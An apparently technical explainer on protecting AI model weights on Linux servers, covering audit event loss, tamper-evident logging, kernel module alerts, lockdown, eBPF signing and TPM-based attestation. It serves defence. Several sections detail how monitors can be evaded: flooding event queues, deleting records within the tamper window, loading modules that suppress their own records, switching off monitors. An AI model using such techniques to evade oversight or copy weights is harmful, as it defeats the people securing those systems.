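When its queue is full, the Linux audit system can either wait or drop events, which probably explains two seemingly contradictory results. Sekar, Kimm and Aich found in *eAudit* (2024) that auditd lost nothing but slowed two test programs about fivefold and eightfold. Jiang, Huang and colleagues found in *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation* (2023) that it dropped nearly every event once their test program reached 1 percent of its top speed. For their tests in *HARDLOG* (2022), Ahmad, Lee and Peinado had to make sure that auditd would wait when its queue was full.

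### How one program crowds out another

Jiang and colleagues studied what happens when one program generates far more events than the monitoring tool can process. The program doesn't need root to do this. All programs share the same collector, so a flood of events from one can cause another's records to be lost.

In their main test, a script ran one busy process on each processor core. The researchers summarise the loss in Sysdig, a monitoring tool from the company that created Falco, as up to 90 percent of events, but their detailed results show losses of about a third on a machine with one core and between 98.5 and 98.9 percent on machines with 32. Sysdig had a single thread to collect events from all the cores, so extra cores added events without adding capacity to process them. With its buffers raised to 768 MB per core, the most the machines could take without crashing, it still lost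 86 to 88 percent on 32 cores.

In a second, more realistic test, the researchers broke into one website while heavy traffic to another site on the same server overloaded the tools. Sysdig and auditd recorded nothing about the intruder's connection in any of the 120 attempts, and the tracing tool LTTng missed it in 107.

Designs that refuse to drop events had the opposite problem, slowing other applications on the host by up to 59.1 percent on average. The researchers' own system, NoDrop, makes each program pay for its own logging:

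1. A thread makes a system call, and the kernel writes the record to a buffer that belongs to that thread alone.
2. While the buffer has room, the thread carries on.
3. When the buffer is full or the thread exits, the kernel pauses the thread and runs the logging code inside the same process, using that thread's share of processor time.
4. The logging code processes the records, and the thread resumes.

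A program that floods NoDrop therefore mostly slows itself. NoDrop lost no events in any of the tests, and other applications ran 4.0 percent slower on average during a flood. Across all the benchmarks, applications took 6.58 percent longer on average than on plain Linux, and 6.30 percent less time than under Sysdig. Some cases were worse than average. For example, Postmark, which imitates a mail server, took about a third longer in one configuration.

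NoDrop is less helpful against tampering. A thread that copies a model in 66 large calls may not fill its buffer, so the records could stay in kernel memory until the thread exits. Jiang and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks on the kernel module from their study.

### Smaller losses in newer systems

Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues built Nitro, an eBPF logger that loses few records and makes tampering detectable (*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, 2025). They tested it on virtual machines with 36 logical cores and 300 GB of memory. They ran each of seven stress tests 30 times, using 16 threads for the loss measurements.

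| System | Lowest loss | Highest loss |
|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2, an earlier tamper-evident logger based on auditd | 31% | 98% |
| eAudit | 0% | 4.9% |
| Nitro | 0% | 2.2% |

Compiling the Linux kernel produced the lowest loss in each row, and a program that only read and wrote produced the highest. The range of 31 to 98 percent applies only to QuickLog2 in these results, although Zhao and colleagues attribute it in their summary to other logging systems in general. eAudit, which has no protection against tampering of this kind, had results close to Nitro's.

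Nitro loses few records partly because it makes them smaller. In one test they averaged 24 bytes, compared with 850 for auditd. It also gives each core its own buffer and signing key, so cores don't have to wait for each other.

Operators shouldn't use the older percentages to predict what a current tool will lose, because Jiang and colleagues ran their tests on Ubuntu 18.04, and both the kernel and the tools have changed a great deal since. Event loss is still a problem, however, and Tetragon's threat model describes event flooding as the main attack that someone inside an ordinary container can make on the tool.

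### The tamper window

The tamper window is the time from an event until its record reaches a machine or device that the server's root user can't control. An attacker who gains control of the kernel during that time can change or remove the record.

Sekar and colleagues measured the window between an event and its record reaching the log by stopping a test program at a random moment and counting the records that arrived afterwards. Sysdig and auditd still had between about 52,000 and 88,000 records in memory, and the research system CamFlow had up to 435,000. The delay approached a second. eAudit shortened the window by a factor of about 100, and it prioritizes important system calls to shorten theirs further.

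Mishra and Sekar later found in *Sealing the Window* that eAudit's window was around 100 milliseconds under heavy load but could grow to several seconds under light load. Each core sent its records in batches, which took a long time to go out when there were few events. By comparison, exploits for three recent Linux vulnerabilities each gained root within 15 milliseconds.

Their improved version, WinSeal, sends each record to a remote server as soon as its user-space program receives it. Its window is 0.7 to 5 milliseconds, with peaks below 10. The total overhead, including eAudit's, was 9.5 percent in their benchmarks. A network interruption lengthens the window because records pile up on the monitored server until the connection returns.

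Most tools batch records because small messages are inefficient. When Ahmad and colleagues wrote to a solid-state drive over USB 3.0, 512 bytes took about 90 microseconds and a megabyte took 4.4 milliseconds, so about 2,000 times as much data took nearly 50 times as long. Sending each record separately is hardly practical for a tool that logs every system call.

### Tags that a later intruder can't forge

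Some systems are designed to make any change to the records detectable if an intruder reaches them. As soon as the kernel creates a record, it computes a tag, a short number that depends on the record and a secret key. Anyone with the key can compute the tag again, and if the record has changed, the two tags won't match.

With a fixed key, this protection ends when the intruder finds the key. Forward-secure tags use a new key for each record:

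1. Before logging starts, an auditor puts a secret starting key on the server and keeps a copy on another machine.
2. The kernel creates record 1 and immediately computes its tag with key 1.
3. The kernel derives key 2 from secret data with a function that is practically impossible to reverse. It then overwrites key 1.
4. It repeats this for every record.
5. An intruder who gets into kernel memory after record 500 finds key 501. They can derive all later keys and forge later records, but they can't recover key 500 or any before it.
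6. The auditor derives the whole series of keys from the saved copy and checks the log.

KennyLoggings, a system from 2020, stores a separate tag with each record. Nitro combines them into one running tag per core. If *Mᵢ* is record number *i* and *Kᵢ* is its key, the running tag is

*Tᵢ* = *Tᵢ₋₁* ⊕ *G*(*Kᵢ*, *Mᵢ*)

Here *G* computes the tag of a single record, and ⊕ (exclusive or) combines two numbers bit by bit. To delete record *i* without detection, an intruder would also have to remove *G*(*Kᵢ*, *Mᵢ*) from the running tag. Computing this value requires *Kᵢ*, which no longer exists on the server.

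The next key comes from a secret state *Sᵢ*, through a function *F* whose output looks random to anyone who doesn't know the state:

*Kᵢ₊₁* = *F*(*Sᵢ*, 1) and *Sᵢ₊₁* = *F*(*Sᵢ*, 0)

Nitro overwrites the old state too. It uses a third output, *F*(*Sᵢ*, 2), to encrypt the copies of the running tag that it periodically saves to disk. Zhao and colleagues criticise KennyLoggings for storing its tags unencrypted, because a log that stops early would look complete if paired with the tag from that point. QuickLog2 avoids this by storing no intermediate tags, but then a failed check shows only that something in the log changed. Nitro's saved tags let the auditor find the last point at which the log was intact.

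Tags can't restore a deleted record. With the settings Zhao and colleagues chose, a signed record can stay in the server's memory for more than a second. If an intruder deletes it during that time, the auditor has proof of tampering but no description of the memory read.

Overload and crashes also make tags harder to interpret. Mishra and Sekar point out that in earlier systems, one dropped record makes every later record impossible to verify. WinSeal, which offers tags as an option, numbers the records and derives each key from the number, so the auditor can check the records after a gap. The auditor can't tell from the gap alone whether overload or an intruder caused it. Ahmad and colleagues note that an ordinary crash can destroy a tag in memory and set off a false tampering alarm.

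### Moving the record out of reach

HardLog protects records by sending them to a separate device. The prototype was a small computer connected by USB and built from about $120 worth of parts. The device accepts new records but deletes old ones only when a remote administrator sends an authenticated command.

HardLog treats 11 system calls as critical, including ptrace. Before one of these calls can run, its record and all earlier records must reach the device. For less critical calls the program doesn't wait, but the record arrives within 15 milliseconds if the server's buffer holds 1 MB. A 10 MB buffer raised the maximum delay to 83 milliseconds. When the buffer is full, HardLog pauses the programs instead of dropping records. It slowed real applications by 6.3 percent on average.

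In *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability*, Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) argue that 15 milliseconds is too long, because a simple form of tampering took about 5 milliseconds on their machine. Their system, OmniLog, copies the record of every system call into memory that the operating system can't reach before letting the call run. It later writes the records to a protected disk, always before the operating system can shut down or restart the machine. OmniLog slowed applications by an average of 3.2 percent on an Arm board and 3.6 percent on an x86 computer. Auditd slowed the same applications by about 29 percent when it logged every call.

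OmniLog looks better on these numbers but is harder to adopt on a GPU server. The x86 version puts the whole operating system inside a virtual machine, and neither prototype had a way to retrieve the logs yet. HardLog needs an extra device and kernel changes.

A record secured before a system call runs can't include the number of bytes the call copied. For a memory read, the record can establish the attempt and the target, but the investigator needs a later record to determine how much was read.

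These systems also differ in which memory reads they record at all. In the configurations that the researchers tested, only OmniLog covered process_vm_readv:

| System | ptrace | Opening /proc/pid/mem | process_vm_readv |
|---|---|---|---|
| eAudit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nitro | Yes | Yes | No |
| HardLog | Yes, safe before the call runs | Yes, safe within 15 ms | No |
| OmniLog | Yes, safe before the call runs | Yes, safe before the call runs | Yes, safe before the call runs |

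An operator could add the missing system call to the other tools. But an operator who installed one of them for its tamper protection and kept the published list of calls would have an unforgeable log that does not record the fastest way to copy the model.

### An administrator who already has root

Forward-secure tags protect only the records the kernel signs before the attacker gets the key. Zhao and colleagues assume that the important records are signed before then. Their attacker starts without root and exploits a flaw to get it. By the time it has root, the kernel has signed the records of the exploit and overwritten the keys.

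This works well for finding out how an outsider got in, but less well for detecting the theft itself, because an outsider normally gains root before reading the model server's memory. If root also gives them the current key, they can forge the log from that point on. The investigator could still prove the break-in but would have to assume that the weights might have been stolen.

An administrator who has had root all along doesn't need to break in, so there may be no earlier record of a break-in to protect. Mishra and Sekar assume that no attacker has root when logging starts. Gandhi and colleagues assume that the people who manage the machine are trustworthy. Neither team claims that its system can handle a dishonest administrator.

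However, these threat models treat root and control of the kernel as nearly the same thing, and an operator can separate them to some extent. If a host keeps root out of kernel memory, an administrator can still read the model server's memory through the standard interfaces, but can't read the signing key. The kernel signs the record of that read. The administrator may be able to delete the record from disk, but can't produce a valid log that omits it. Forward-secure tags are therefore useful against insiders on such a host.

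The condition is hard to meet. Anyone who can read the current key can forge everything logged after it, so the operator has to prevent reads of kernel memory as well as changes to it. This requires blocking unapproved kernel modules and access to special files such as /proc/kcore. Nitro keeps its keys in eBPF storage, which root can ordinarily inspect, so the operator has to block that access too. Someone other than the administrator has to install the starting key, and an unexpected restart needs investigation, because logging then begins again with the administrator already present.

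If the administrator gets into kernel memory, the record of that step may still be good evidence, provided the kernel signs it before the new code runs. If the log shows an unexplained module load, an investigator may not be able to trust the entries after it.

### When a theft leaves one record

Average loss is a poor measure for memory reads because a theft may generate very few records. Someone who copies the model through /proc/pid/mem passes the access check once. A tool that loses 2 percent of events at random has a 1 in 50 chance of missing that check, while one that loses 90 percent will probably miss it.

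Copying a 140 GB model with process_vm_readv takes 66 calls, but an overload can lose the records of all of them. If each record had an independent 90 percent chance of being lost, the chance of losing all 66 would be 0.9⁶⁶, or about 0.1 percent. Losses aren't independent, though, because the copying takes about 14 seconds and an overload can easily last longer. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, an intruder's connection involved many events, and the tools usually lost every one.

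The best way to lose fewer records is to record fewer events. The high losses came from tools that logged dozens of common system calls, or all of them. A rule that matches only attach-level access to the model server might produce a few records a day, and ordinary file writes wouldn't add any to the queue.

Narrow rules help only if the filter runs before the queue, as it can in Tetragon. A narrow Falco rule reduces the number of alerts but may not reduce the load. Broad audit rules written for another purpose would also share the queue with the narrow ones. An operator who needs both could collect the memory events with a separate tool.

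The operator should also have an alert for lost events. Tetragon's documentation recommends monitoring several counters, including `tetragon_observer_ringbuf_events_lost_total` for events lost from the ring buffer and `tetragon_bpf_missed_events_total` for events that its kernel programs missed. The audit system's status command also reports the number of lost records. These counters don't identify the missing events, but they should rarely increase on a host with narrow rules, so any increase is worth investigating. Another machine should collect the counters regularly, because someone with root access to the server could alter them later.

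Tetragon can also limit the rate of events from each control group, such as a container. When a group exceeds the limit, Tetragon restricts its events and sends a `THROTTLE_START` notice. This protects other workloads from a flood of events, but it creates a gap in the records. A busy but harmless job can also trigger the limit. On a model-serving host, the operator should treat the notice as the start of a period when records may be incomplete, and check what else happened during it.

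Immediate forwarding is affordable when there are only a few records. A delay of 90 microseconds is prohibitive for 100,000 records a second and irrelevant for ten a day. If a record of someone opening /proc/pid/mem leaves the server within 5 milliseconds, a thief copying at 10 GB per second has at most 50 MB by then. An audit record of process_vm_readv takes longer, because the kernel creates it only when the first call ends, which may be 2 GB into the copy. (An administrator may stop the forwarding beforehand, in which case the missing heartbeat has to raise the alarm.)

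Narrow rules produce few events, so a forwarder that waits for a full batch may hold the only record of a theft for seconds or even hours. The operator should set the forwarder to send each record immediately, then test it with a single memory read on an otherwise quiet host.

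## Kernel module alerts and integrity measurement

An attacker with user-space root who loads their own kernel module gains kernel-level access and can change what the monitoring tools report. The record of that load may therefore be the last event an investigator can trust.

### Before or after the module runs

Loading a module from a file takes several steps:

1. A program with root privileges makes the system call finit_module and identifies an open file. (An older call, init_module, passes the module's code from the program's own memory.)
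2. The kernel consults its security modules and reads the file.
3. If the kernel's configuration includes signature checking, it checks the module's signature.
4. The kernel calls the module's start-up function, and the module's code runs inside the kernel for the first time.
5. The system call returns.

The audit system creates its record at step 5, after the module has run. Falco's default alert includes the result of the call, so it also depends on step 5. A module that interferes with monitoring could therefore suppress the record of its own loading.

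Tetragon can report the load earlier. The example policy in Tetragon's *Monitor Linux Kernel Modules* creates one event when the kernel reads the file and another just before step 4. In the published example, they are about 85 microseconds apart. Both events are in Tetragon's queue before the module runs, although the module might still alter the queue before the user-space program reads it. Nobody can respond to an alert in 85 microseconds, so a defender who wants to keep a module out has to configure the system in advance to refuse it.

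### What the tools record

These audit rules cover loading and unloading:

```
-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -S init_module,finit_module,delete_module -F key=module_change
-a always,exit -F arch=b32 -S init_module,finit_module,delete_module -F key=module_change
```

The resulting records give the module's name, the program that loaded it, the account and the login identity. They don't show whether the module had a valid signature.

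Elastic's ready-made query *Kernel Driver Load* searches such records for both module-loading calls, but Elastic rates it as low severity, with a risk score of 21 out of 100. Its *Kernel Module Load via insmod* query looks for the `insmod` program and has a score of 47. Elastic notes in the second query that manual loading "should not be at all common". Any unexplained load on a model server that has finished starting up deserves a higher rating than either of these.

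Tetragon's module policy records the file's full path, the module's name and its taint flags. A taint flag is a mark the kernel sets on itself after loading code that its developers can't vouch for. In one example, an administrator loads a test module through sudo, and the event includes the flags "out of tree" (from outside the official kernel source) and "unsigned", along with the administrator's login identity. The same policy reports when someone removes a module.

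A second policy adds a field called `signature_ok`. A false or missing value is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that someone has compromised the system. The field depends on the kernel having signature checking, and a driver that the operator compiled locally may be unsigned. Tetragon's documentation is therefore wrong to treat a false or missing value as proof of compromise.

Falco has a default rule called "Linux Kernel Module Injection Detected". Falco tags it for both hosts and containers, but its condition requires the loading program to be in a container. An administrator who loads a module directly on the host doesn't trigger it. This short rule covers the host:

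```yaml
- rule: Kernel module loaded on host
  desc: A program outside any container loaded a kernel module
  condition: kernel_module_load and not container
  output: >
    Kernel module loaded on host | arguments=%proc.args res=%evt.res
    exe=%proc.exepath parent=%proc.pname gparent=%proc.aname[2]
    user=%user.name loginuid=%user.loginuid
  priority: CRITICAL
  tags: [host, mitre_persistence, TA0003]
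```

The default rule's output labels the loading program's command-line arguments as the module. This works for the usual loading tools, whose arguments name the module, but a program that makes the system call directly may have unrelated arguments.

Some module loads are triggered in a container but carried out on the host. In another of Tetragon's examples, a privileged container mounts an XFS disk image, which requires the kernel's XFS module. The kernel itself starts modprobe, the program that loads modules, outside the container and with no login identity. Falco's default rule should miss this load, and an audit record of it would show only modprobe. Tetragon's policy also reports the original request, including the container's name, 0.15 milliseconds before modprobe starts. The kernel loads these modules from the host's own files, so a container can't supply its own code this way,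 but it may cause the kernel to load an old driver with a known flaw.

| Tool | When it records the load | What it adds | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| auditd | After the module's code has run | Module name, login identity, result | No signature status; needs a rule |
| Tetragon | Before the module's code runs | File path, taint flags, signature status, original container | Needs the two module policies |
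| Falco | After the module's code has run | Ancestors of the loading program | Default rule ignores loads on the host |

### GPU drivers and other lawful loads

A GPU driver consists of at least one kernel module and usually several. Every GPU server therefore loads privileged vendor code, and the "out of tree" flag is normal there. If the operator monitors the server with Falco's own kernel module, loading that module also causes an alert.

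Most legitimate module loads happen during boot. If 1,000 hosts each restart once a month and load 100 modules each time, they generate 1.2 million routine loads a year. An operator can exclude these from alerts by enabling alerting only after boot finishes. The sensor may also start after the GPU driver loads and miss that event. In both cases, the operator can cover the gap by comparing the list of loaded modules with an approved list once boot finishes.

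After that, a load should be rare enough to investigate individually. A few details help to separate maintenance from an intrusion:

- A system service normally loads the driver at start-up. A load from a login session needs a matching maintenance approval.
- The file should come from the directory for the running kernel's modules. A path in someone's home directory, as in Tetragon's example, is suspicious.
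- The name, version and signature should match the driver that the operator installed. The name alone is weak evidence because whoever writes a module chooses its name.

NVIDIA's software may not load one part of its driver until a program first uses the GPU, which can be long after boot. The operator can avoid the resulting false alarm by loading that part at boot. Replacing a driver without a restart also produces an unload and a load. Restarting the machine for driver updates makes it briefly unavailable, but any module load after boot is then unusual.

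### Refusing modules

A kernel that enforces module signatures loads only modules with a valid signature from a trusted key. Without enforcement, it may load an unsigned module and only set a taint flag. Sidero Labs enables enforcement by default in Talos Linux, an operating system for container clusters, with the boot setting `module.sig_enforce=1`. Talos also restricts writes to other processes' memory through `/proc/pid/mem`, but copying model weights requires only read access.

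A module signature can be trusted only if the private key is protected. Some servers recompile the GPU driver after each kernel update and sign it locally. If the private key is stored on the server, an attacker with root access can also sign a malicious module. The operator should build and sign drivers on another machine. A properly signed driver can still have flaws, so an old one may give an attacker a way into the kernel.

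Linux has a simpler control, `kernel.modules_disabled`. When an administrator sets it to 1, the kernel blocks all module loading and unloading until the next restart, and root can't change it back. This suits a model server, which rarely needs new modules once the GPU driver is running. The operator has to first load every module the host might need later, including file-system and network modules. If a GPU hangs and its driver needs reloading, the operator has to restart the host.

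An attacker who can restart the machine may be able to start it with weaker settings. Secure Boot makes this harder because, as Cloudflare describes it, each stage of start-up verifies the next before handing over control. An unexpected restart of a model server is still worth an alert.

### Lockdown and the monitoring tools

Lockdown is a kernel feature that limits what root can do to the running kernel. Matthew Garrett, who spent seven years getting it into Linux, explains on the blog mjg59 that root and the kernel are separate in principle but that the boundary has historically been "very porous". Lockdown closes known gaps in two modes:

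- Integrity mode prevents root from changing the kernel, for example by writing to its memory or loading an unsigned module.
- Confidentiality mode also prevents root from reading kernel memory, which may contain secrets such as signing keys.

Neither lockdown mode prevents a privileged memory read through ptrace, process_vm_readv or /proc/pid/mem. Lockdown keeps the attacker in user space, where a monitor can still observe the read.

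In Android's copy of the kernel source, lockdown restricts kprobes and reading kernel memory with BPF only in confidentiality mode. The Linux man-pages' *kernel_lockdown(7)* lists restrictions on BPF and kprobes without distinguishing confidentiality mode from integrity mode, so an operator might conclude that any lockdown disables runtime security tools.

Confidentiality mode blocks the functions that eBPF tools need to read kernel memory. Tetragon's *FAQ* warns that Tetragon's programs fail to load in this mode, with the error "operation not permitted", and recommends integrity mode. bpftrace, a tracing tool built on eBPF, cannot work without the blocked functions, according to its documentation. Tracee and Falco's eBPF collector also read kernel memory, so they will probably have the same problem. Auditd doesn't depend on these functions and keeps working.

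The restriction is so broad because the kernel has no good way to mark which parts of its memory contain secrets. Garrett therefore blocked access to all of it and advises general-purpose distributions to use integrity mode.

This creates a conflict for a host that protects its logs with forward-secure tags, which work only if root can't read the signing key. According to Datadog's list of restrictions, only confidentiality mode blocks /proc/kcore. An operator can choose confidentiality mode and rely on auditd, or choose integrity mode and block /proc/kcore another way. Garrett describes a version of the second approach in which SELinux, another security module, applies the confidentiality restrictions to most processes and exempts approved ones. General-purpose distributions are unlikely to do this much work, but a company that guards valuable weights could reasonably do it. Blocking /proc/kcore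 also closes one route to the weights.

When lockdown refuses an operation, the kernel logs a message naming the process and the blocked feature. Few legitimate programs on a model server should cause one, so the operator can use these messages as an alert. The active mode on each host, shown in /sys/kernel/security/lockdown, is also worth checking because someone with console access may be able to disable lockdown. Remote management consoles therefore need the same protection as root accounts.

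### Kernel flaws and eBPF programs

Module controls don't help if the attacker enters the kernel through a flaw in its existing code. Such an attack may not load any file or module, so the monitor may have no equivalent of a module-load event to detect. It can still leave indirect signs, such as a crash or a process that suddenly has root.

Patching takes time even for a well-staffed operator. *shirudo*, a conference slide deck by Fastabend, Borkmann and Mutsuzaki, cites a company that updates and restarts its edge servers on a four-week cycle. When the kernel flaw CopyFail became public in May 2026, an emergency block built with eBPF took 26 to 30 hours to reach the whole fleet.

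Root can also run code in the kernel by loading an eBPF program. The verifier's checks make these programs much less powerful than modules, but a tracing program can read process memory without going through the access check, and some programs can change what a system call returns. An attacker who loads one is somewhere between the user-space root attacker and the kernel-level attacker in power.

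Every eBPF program loaded from user space goes through the bpf system call, which an audit rule can record. The audit system also creates a separate short record when a program loads or unloads, but that record identifies the program only by a number. Falco's July 2025 overview compares the "BPF Program Not Profiled" rule to the rule for module injection. The operator has to install the BPF rule separately and exempt known tools, including the monitor. On a host that runs only one eBPF sensor, new programs should mostly appear when that sensor starts or receives a new policy.

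### Signing eBPF programs

Signing an eBPF program is harder than signing a module, because the loading software usually changes the program to fit the running kernel. A signature on the original file would no longer match. The scheme that the kernel's BPF maintainers accept works around this:

1. The developer puts the real program into a map, a data store that eBPF programs can use.
2. The developer writes a small loader program that contains the map's hash, and signs the loader.
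3. The kernel checks the loader's signature.
4. The loader checks the map against the hash and then loads the real program.

The kernel itself verifies only the loader. Hornet, a proposed security module, would have the kernel verify the maps too. Its April 2026 cover letter, *Reintroduce Hornet LSM*, argues that access decisions should come after verification so that the kernel can base them on a known result. According to the Linux kernel documentation for Hornet, the module would classify each program and pass the result to other security modules, which could then refuse the program.

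The BPF maintainers rejected Hornet, partly because it inspects BPF's internal data. On 2 June 2026 Torvalds wrote that he would never merge it and wanted it out of linux-next, the tree where developers combine changes for future versions. In *-next status as at v7.1-rc6*, Moore (2026) quotes that message and defends the work. Two days later, Torvalds (2026) replied that a security module doesn't need the result of a signature check, because a program that fails the check doesn't load.

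His argument holds for a program with a bad signature, but it doesn't settle the case of an unsigned program, which the kernel can still load unless a separate policy refuses it. An operator therefore can't assume that a kernel that supports eBPF signing will reject an attacker's program. Hornet would also have had limits. *security: Hornet LSM*, an earlier version of the patch, excludes theft of the signing key and attacks after a program has loaded.

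In November 2026, Isovalent's *Cisco and OpenAI introduce Shirudo* announced a different approach, a rewrite of Tetragon that delivers small, signed eBPF programs to block attacks on unpatched software. Fastabend and colleagues present a design in which Shirudo starts early in boot, then controls every use of the bpf system call, including by root. It also keeps a history of operations in the server's Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a hardware security chip. OpenNET's *Cisco и OpenAI развивают Shirudo, BPF-платформу для блокирования уязвимостей до их исправления* (2026) reports that root can't bypass or disable the protection.

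If that holds up in practice, it would close much of the gap that unsigned eBPF programs leave. But the platform is about two weeks old, and its protection depends on the kernel it runs on. Operators who adopt it should also expect more legitimate eBPF loads, because each new protective patch is itself an eBPF load.

### How IMA measures files

The Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) is a part of the Linux kernel that records hashes of files as the machine uses them. A hash is a short number computed from a file's contents, and with a cryptographic function any change to the file gives a different hash. A remote machine can use the record to check what the server has run:

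1. At boot, IMA starts a list in kernel memory. The first entry summarises the measurements that the firmware and boot software made before Linux started.
2. Before the kernel runs a program or loads a module that IMA's policy covers, IMA hashes the file.
3. IMA appends an entry with the hash and the file's path to the list.
4. IMA extends a register in the TPM with a hash of that entry. The TPM joins the register's old value to the new hash, hashes the two together and stores the result.
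5. A remote verifier sends the server a fresh random number and asks for proof.
6. The TPM signs the register's value together with the random number, using a key that never leaves the chip. The server sends this signature and the full list.
7. The verifier checks the signature and recomputes the register from the list. It then compares each file's hash with a list of approved ones.

With *R* for the register, *dᵢ* for the hash of entry *i*, *H* for the hash function and ∥ for joining two values, step 4 is

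*Rᵢ* = *H*(*Rᵢ₋₁* ∥ *dᵢ*)

Software can extend this register but can't set it to a chosen value, and only a restart clears it. The random number prevents an attacker from reusing a signature from before the intrusion.

IMA's appraisal feature can block a file whose hash or signature is wrong, which measurement alone can't do. According to the Linux man-pages, a kernel under lockdown accepts a module without an ordinary module signature if the module's file passes IMA appraisal.

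### Three entries

Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so this example replaces *H* with a toy function that multiplies the old register value by 31, adds the entry's number and keeps the last three digits. The register starts at 0. The server loads its GPU driver, runs Python, and then loads an unapproved module.

| Entry | File | Number | Calculation | Register afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
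| 1 | GPU driver | 214 | 0 × 31 + 214 = 214 | 214 |
| 2 | Python | 583 | 214 × 31 + 583 = 7,217 | 217 |
| 3 | Unknown module | 377 | 217 × 31 + 377 = 7,104 | 104 |

The TPM signs the value 104. The verifier recomputes 104 from the list, which confirms that the list matches the register. It then finds that 377 is not an approved number and raises an alarm.

If the module removes its own entry from the list in kernel memory, the verifier computes 217 from the two remaining entries, but the signed value is still 104. If the module instead replaces its entry with that of an approved debugger, number 902, the verifier computes 217 × 31 + 902 = 7,629, which gives 629 and doesn't match either. An attacker could easily find another list that produces 104 with this toy function, but finding a match is practically impossible with a real function such as SHA-256.

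If IMA's policy covers modules and the kernel reads a module from a file, IMA updates the TPM's register before the module runs. The module may then control the kernel, but it can't undo the update, so attestation is stronger evidence of the load than an audit record.

The alarm is slower, however. A verifier that checks every 30 seconds may detect the module only after the attacker has copied a 140 GB model within memory, which takes about 14 seconds. The attacker can also stop the server from responding, so the verifier has to treat a missing response as a failure.

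### What a clean result proves

A clean result shows that the files on the list had approved contents when the kernel used them, and that nobody has removed or altered an entry since the machine started. This assumes that the TPM is genuine and that the kernel was still measuring files correctly.

Attestation doesn't show what the approved programs did. An administrator who copies the model server's memory with an approved debugger doesn't change any measured file. If the debugger is already on the measurement list from an earlier legitimate session, the theft doesn't add an entry either. Attestation can therefore support an audit record of the read by showing that the host was running the expected software, but it can't replace that record.

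IMA also does not check the kernel's memory after loading. If an attacker changes the kernel through a flaw, the files on disk stay the same and the register still matches the measurement list. The altered kernel can also stop adding entries to the list, so every later check may find nothing wrong. Most eBPF programs are missing from the list because IMA measures files and these programs are loaded through a system call, though the list may include the tool that loaded them.

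### False alarms and gaps with Keylime

Keylime is an open-source attestation system that began at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Its agent runs on the monitored server and sends the TPM's signature and the IMA list to a verifier on another machine. The operator gives the verifier a policy that lists approved hashes and paths to ignore.

Software updates can cause false alarms. If an update replaces 200 files on 1,000 hosts and the new policy is missing one of the new hashes, every host that runs that file fails its next check, which could produce 1,000 alerts. Grouping the alerts by hash reduces them to one case, but it is better to generate the policy from the same packages that the hosts will install and distribute it before the update. The operator should also make sure that the verifier keeps checking a host after a failure. Otherwise, a false alarm will leave the host without attestation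 until someone clears it.

A model server deployed from a fixed image is easier to attest than a general-purpose machine because its approved list changes only when the image does. Installing tools or compiling code on the running server makes the policy much harder to maintain.

Administrators usually respond to repeated false alarms by ignoring more paths, which creates gaps. Intruders often put tools in temporary directories because the contents change constantly, which also makes those directories tempting to exclude. It is safer to mount these directories so that programs in them can't run.

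IMA can also miss scripts. When Python runs a script, the kernel executes the Python interpreter, which opens the script as data. A policy that measures only executed programs and modules therefore records the interpreter but not the script. On a model server, where Python is already approved, a script like the one in the tj-actions attack might not add anything unusual to the measurement list. IMA can cover scripts that root runs by measuring every file root opens, but then ordinary logs and data files also appear on the list and cause false alarms.

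### Searching a running kernel

Run-time integrity checks examine the kernel's memory instead of the files it was loaded from. They may detect changes that IMA can't, even if the attacker exploited a flaw and never loaded a module.

Tracee has two checks of this kind. The `hooked_syscall` event reports entries in the kernel's table of system call addresses that point outside the kernel's normal code. A rootkit, malicious software that hides an intruder's activity, may change an address so that its own code runs first. The `hidden_kernel_module` event reports modules that appear in one of the kernel's internal records but not in another, since a rootkit may remove itself from the list that administrators see.

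Aqua Security rates its tool Tracee as high at detecting module loads, medium at detecting rootkits that arrive after Tracee starts, and low at detecting rootkits already present or unknown kernel flaws. These ratings are the company's own judgement, but they are plausible, and the company is unusually frank for a security vendor.

These checks are less suited to detecting memory theft than ordinary rootkits. A rootkit needs to stay hidden for months, so it changes the kernel in ways that a search may find. A module that only copies the weights doesn't have to redirect system calls or hide from module lists, and it can unload when it has finished. The hidden-module and system call checks may then both find nothing, which leaves the load and unload events as the main evidence.

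The search also runs inside the kernel it examines. Aqua Security advises operators to start Tracee as early as possible in boot and to verify the kernel's integrity with external tools before trusting Tracee's output.

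## Whether a monitor can survive an attacker in the kernel

Auditd, Falco, Tetragon and Tracee all depend on the kernel of the machine they monitor. A sceptic can argue that they become worthless once an attacker controls that kernel:

1. The sensor's code and data are in the kernel's memory or under the kernel's control.
2. A kernel-level attacker can change anything there.
3. People outside the host know only what the host reports.

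If all of this is true, a host under the attacker's control can produce the same logs as a healthy one, so normal-looking logs can't rule out a compromise.

The argument applies only to what the host reports after the attacker enters the kernel. Records that reached another machine or an external log device before then are still good evidence.

All four tools depend on the kernel in this way. Audit rules and eBPF programs are in kernel memory. The user-space part of each tool is an ordinary process, so the kernel controls its memory, files and network connections.

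On a standard host, a kernel-level attacker also has the freedom that the argument assumes. Cloudflare explains that kernel modules are not isolated from each other or from the core kernel, so any module can access everything. One malicious module can therefore make the whole operating system untrustworthy, even if the machine started with Secure Boot. Only something beneath the kernel, such as a hypervisor, can firmly limit what code in the kernel can do.

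The claim that outsiders know only what the host reports is the easiest to make false, because an operator can add an observer that doesn't depend on the host.

### Root without kernel code

The developers of Tetragon and Tracee seem to disagree about whether a monitor can withstand an attacker who has root in user space. Tetragon's developers say that no monitoring data from a host can be trusted once an attacker has root there. Aqua Security, which develops Tracee, says that Tracee has a strong security boundary against root because user-space programs can't get past its active hooks.

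Aqua Security and Tetragon's developers agree on most of the facts, including that root can stop the tool, remove its eBPF programs or change the data those programs use. Aqua Security's guarantee holds only while Tracee is running and intact, whereas Tetragon's developers describe a host where the attacker may already have interfered with the tool.

Suppose an attacker gains root at 10:00, reads the model server's memory at 10:01 and switches off the monitor at 10:02. The read passed through an active hook, so the monitor could record it, and the record survives if it left the host before 10:02. If the attacker switches off the monitor first, it doesn't record the read. Aqua Security points out that other monitoring may still detect that the monitor was switched off.

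An investigator usually doesn't know which of these happened. An alert about a memory read is worth pursuing even if someone had root on the host, because an attacker has little reason to reveal their own theft. However, Tetragon's developers warn that root can inject false events, so the account named in the alert may belong to someone innocent. If a host where someone had root produces no alert, that is very weak evidence that nobody read the memory.

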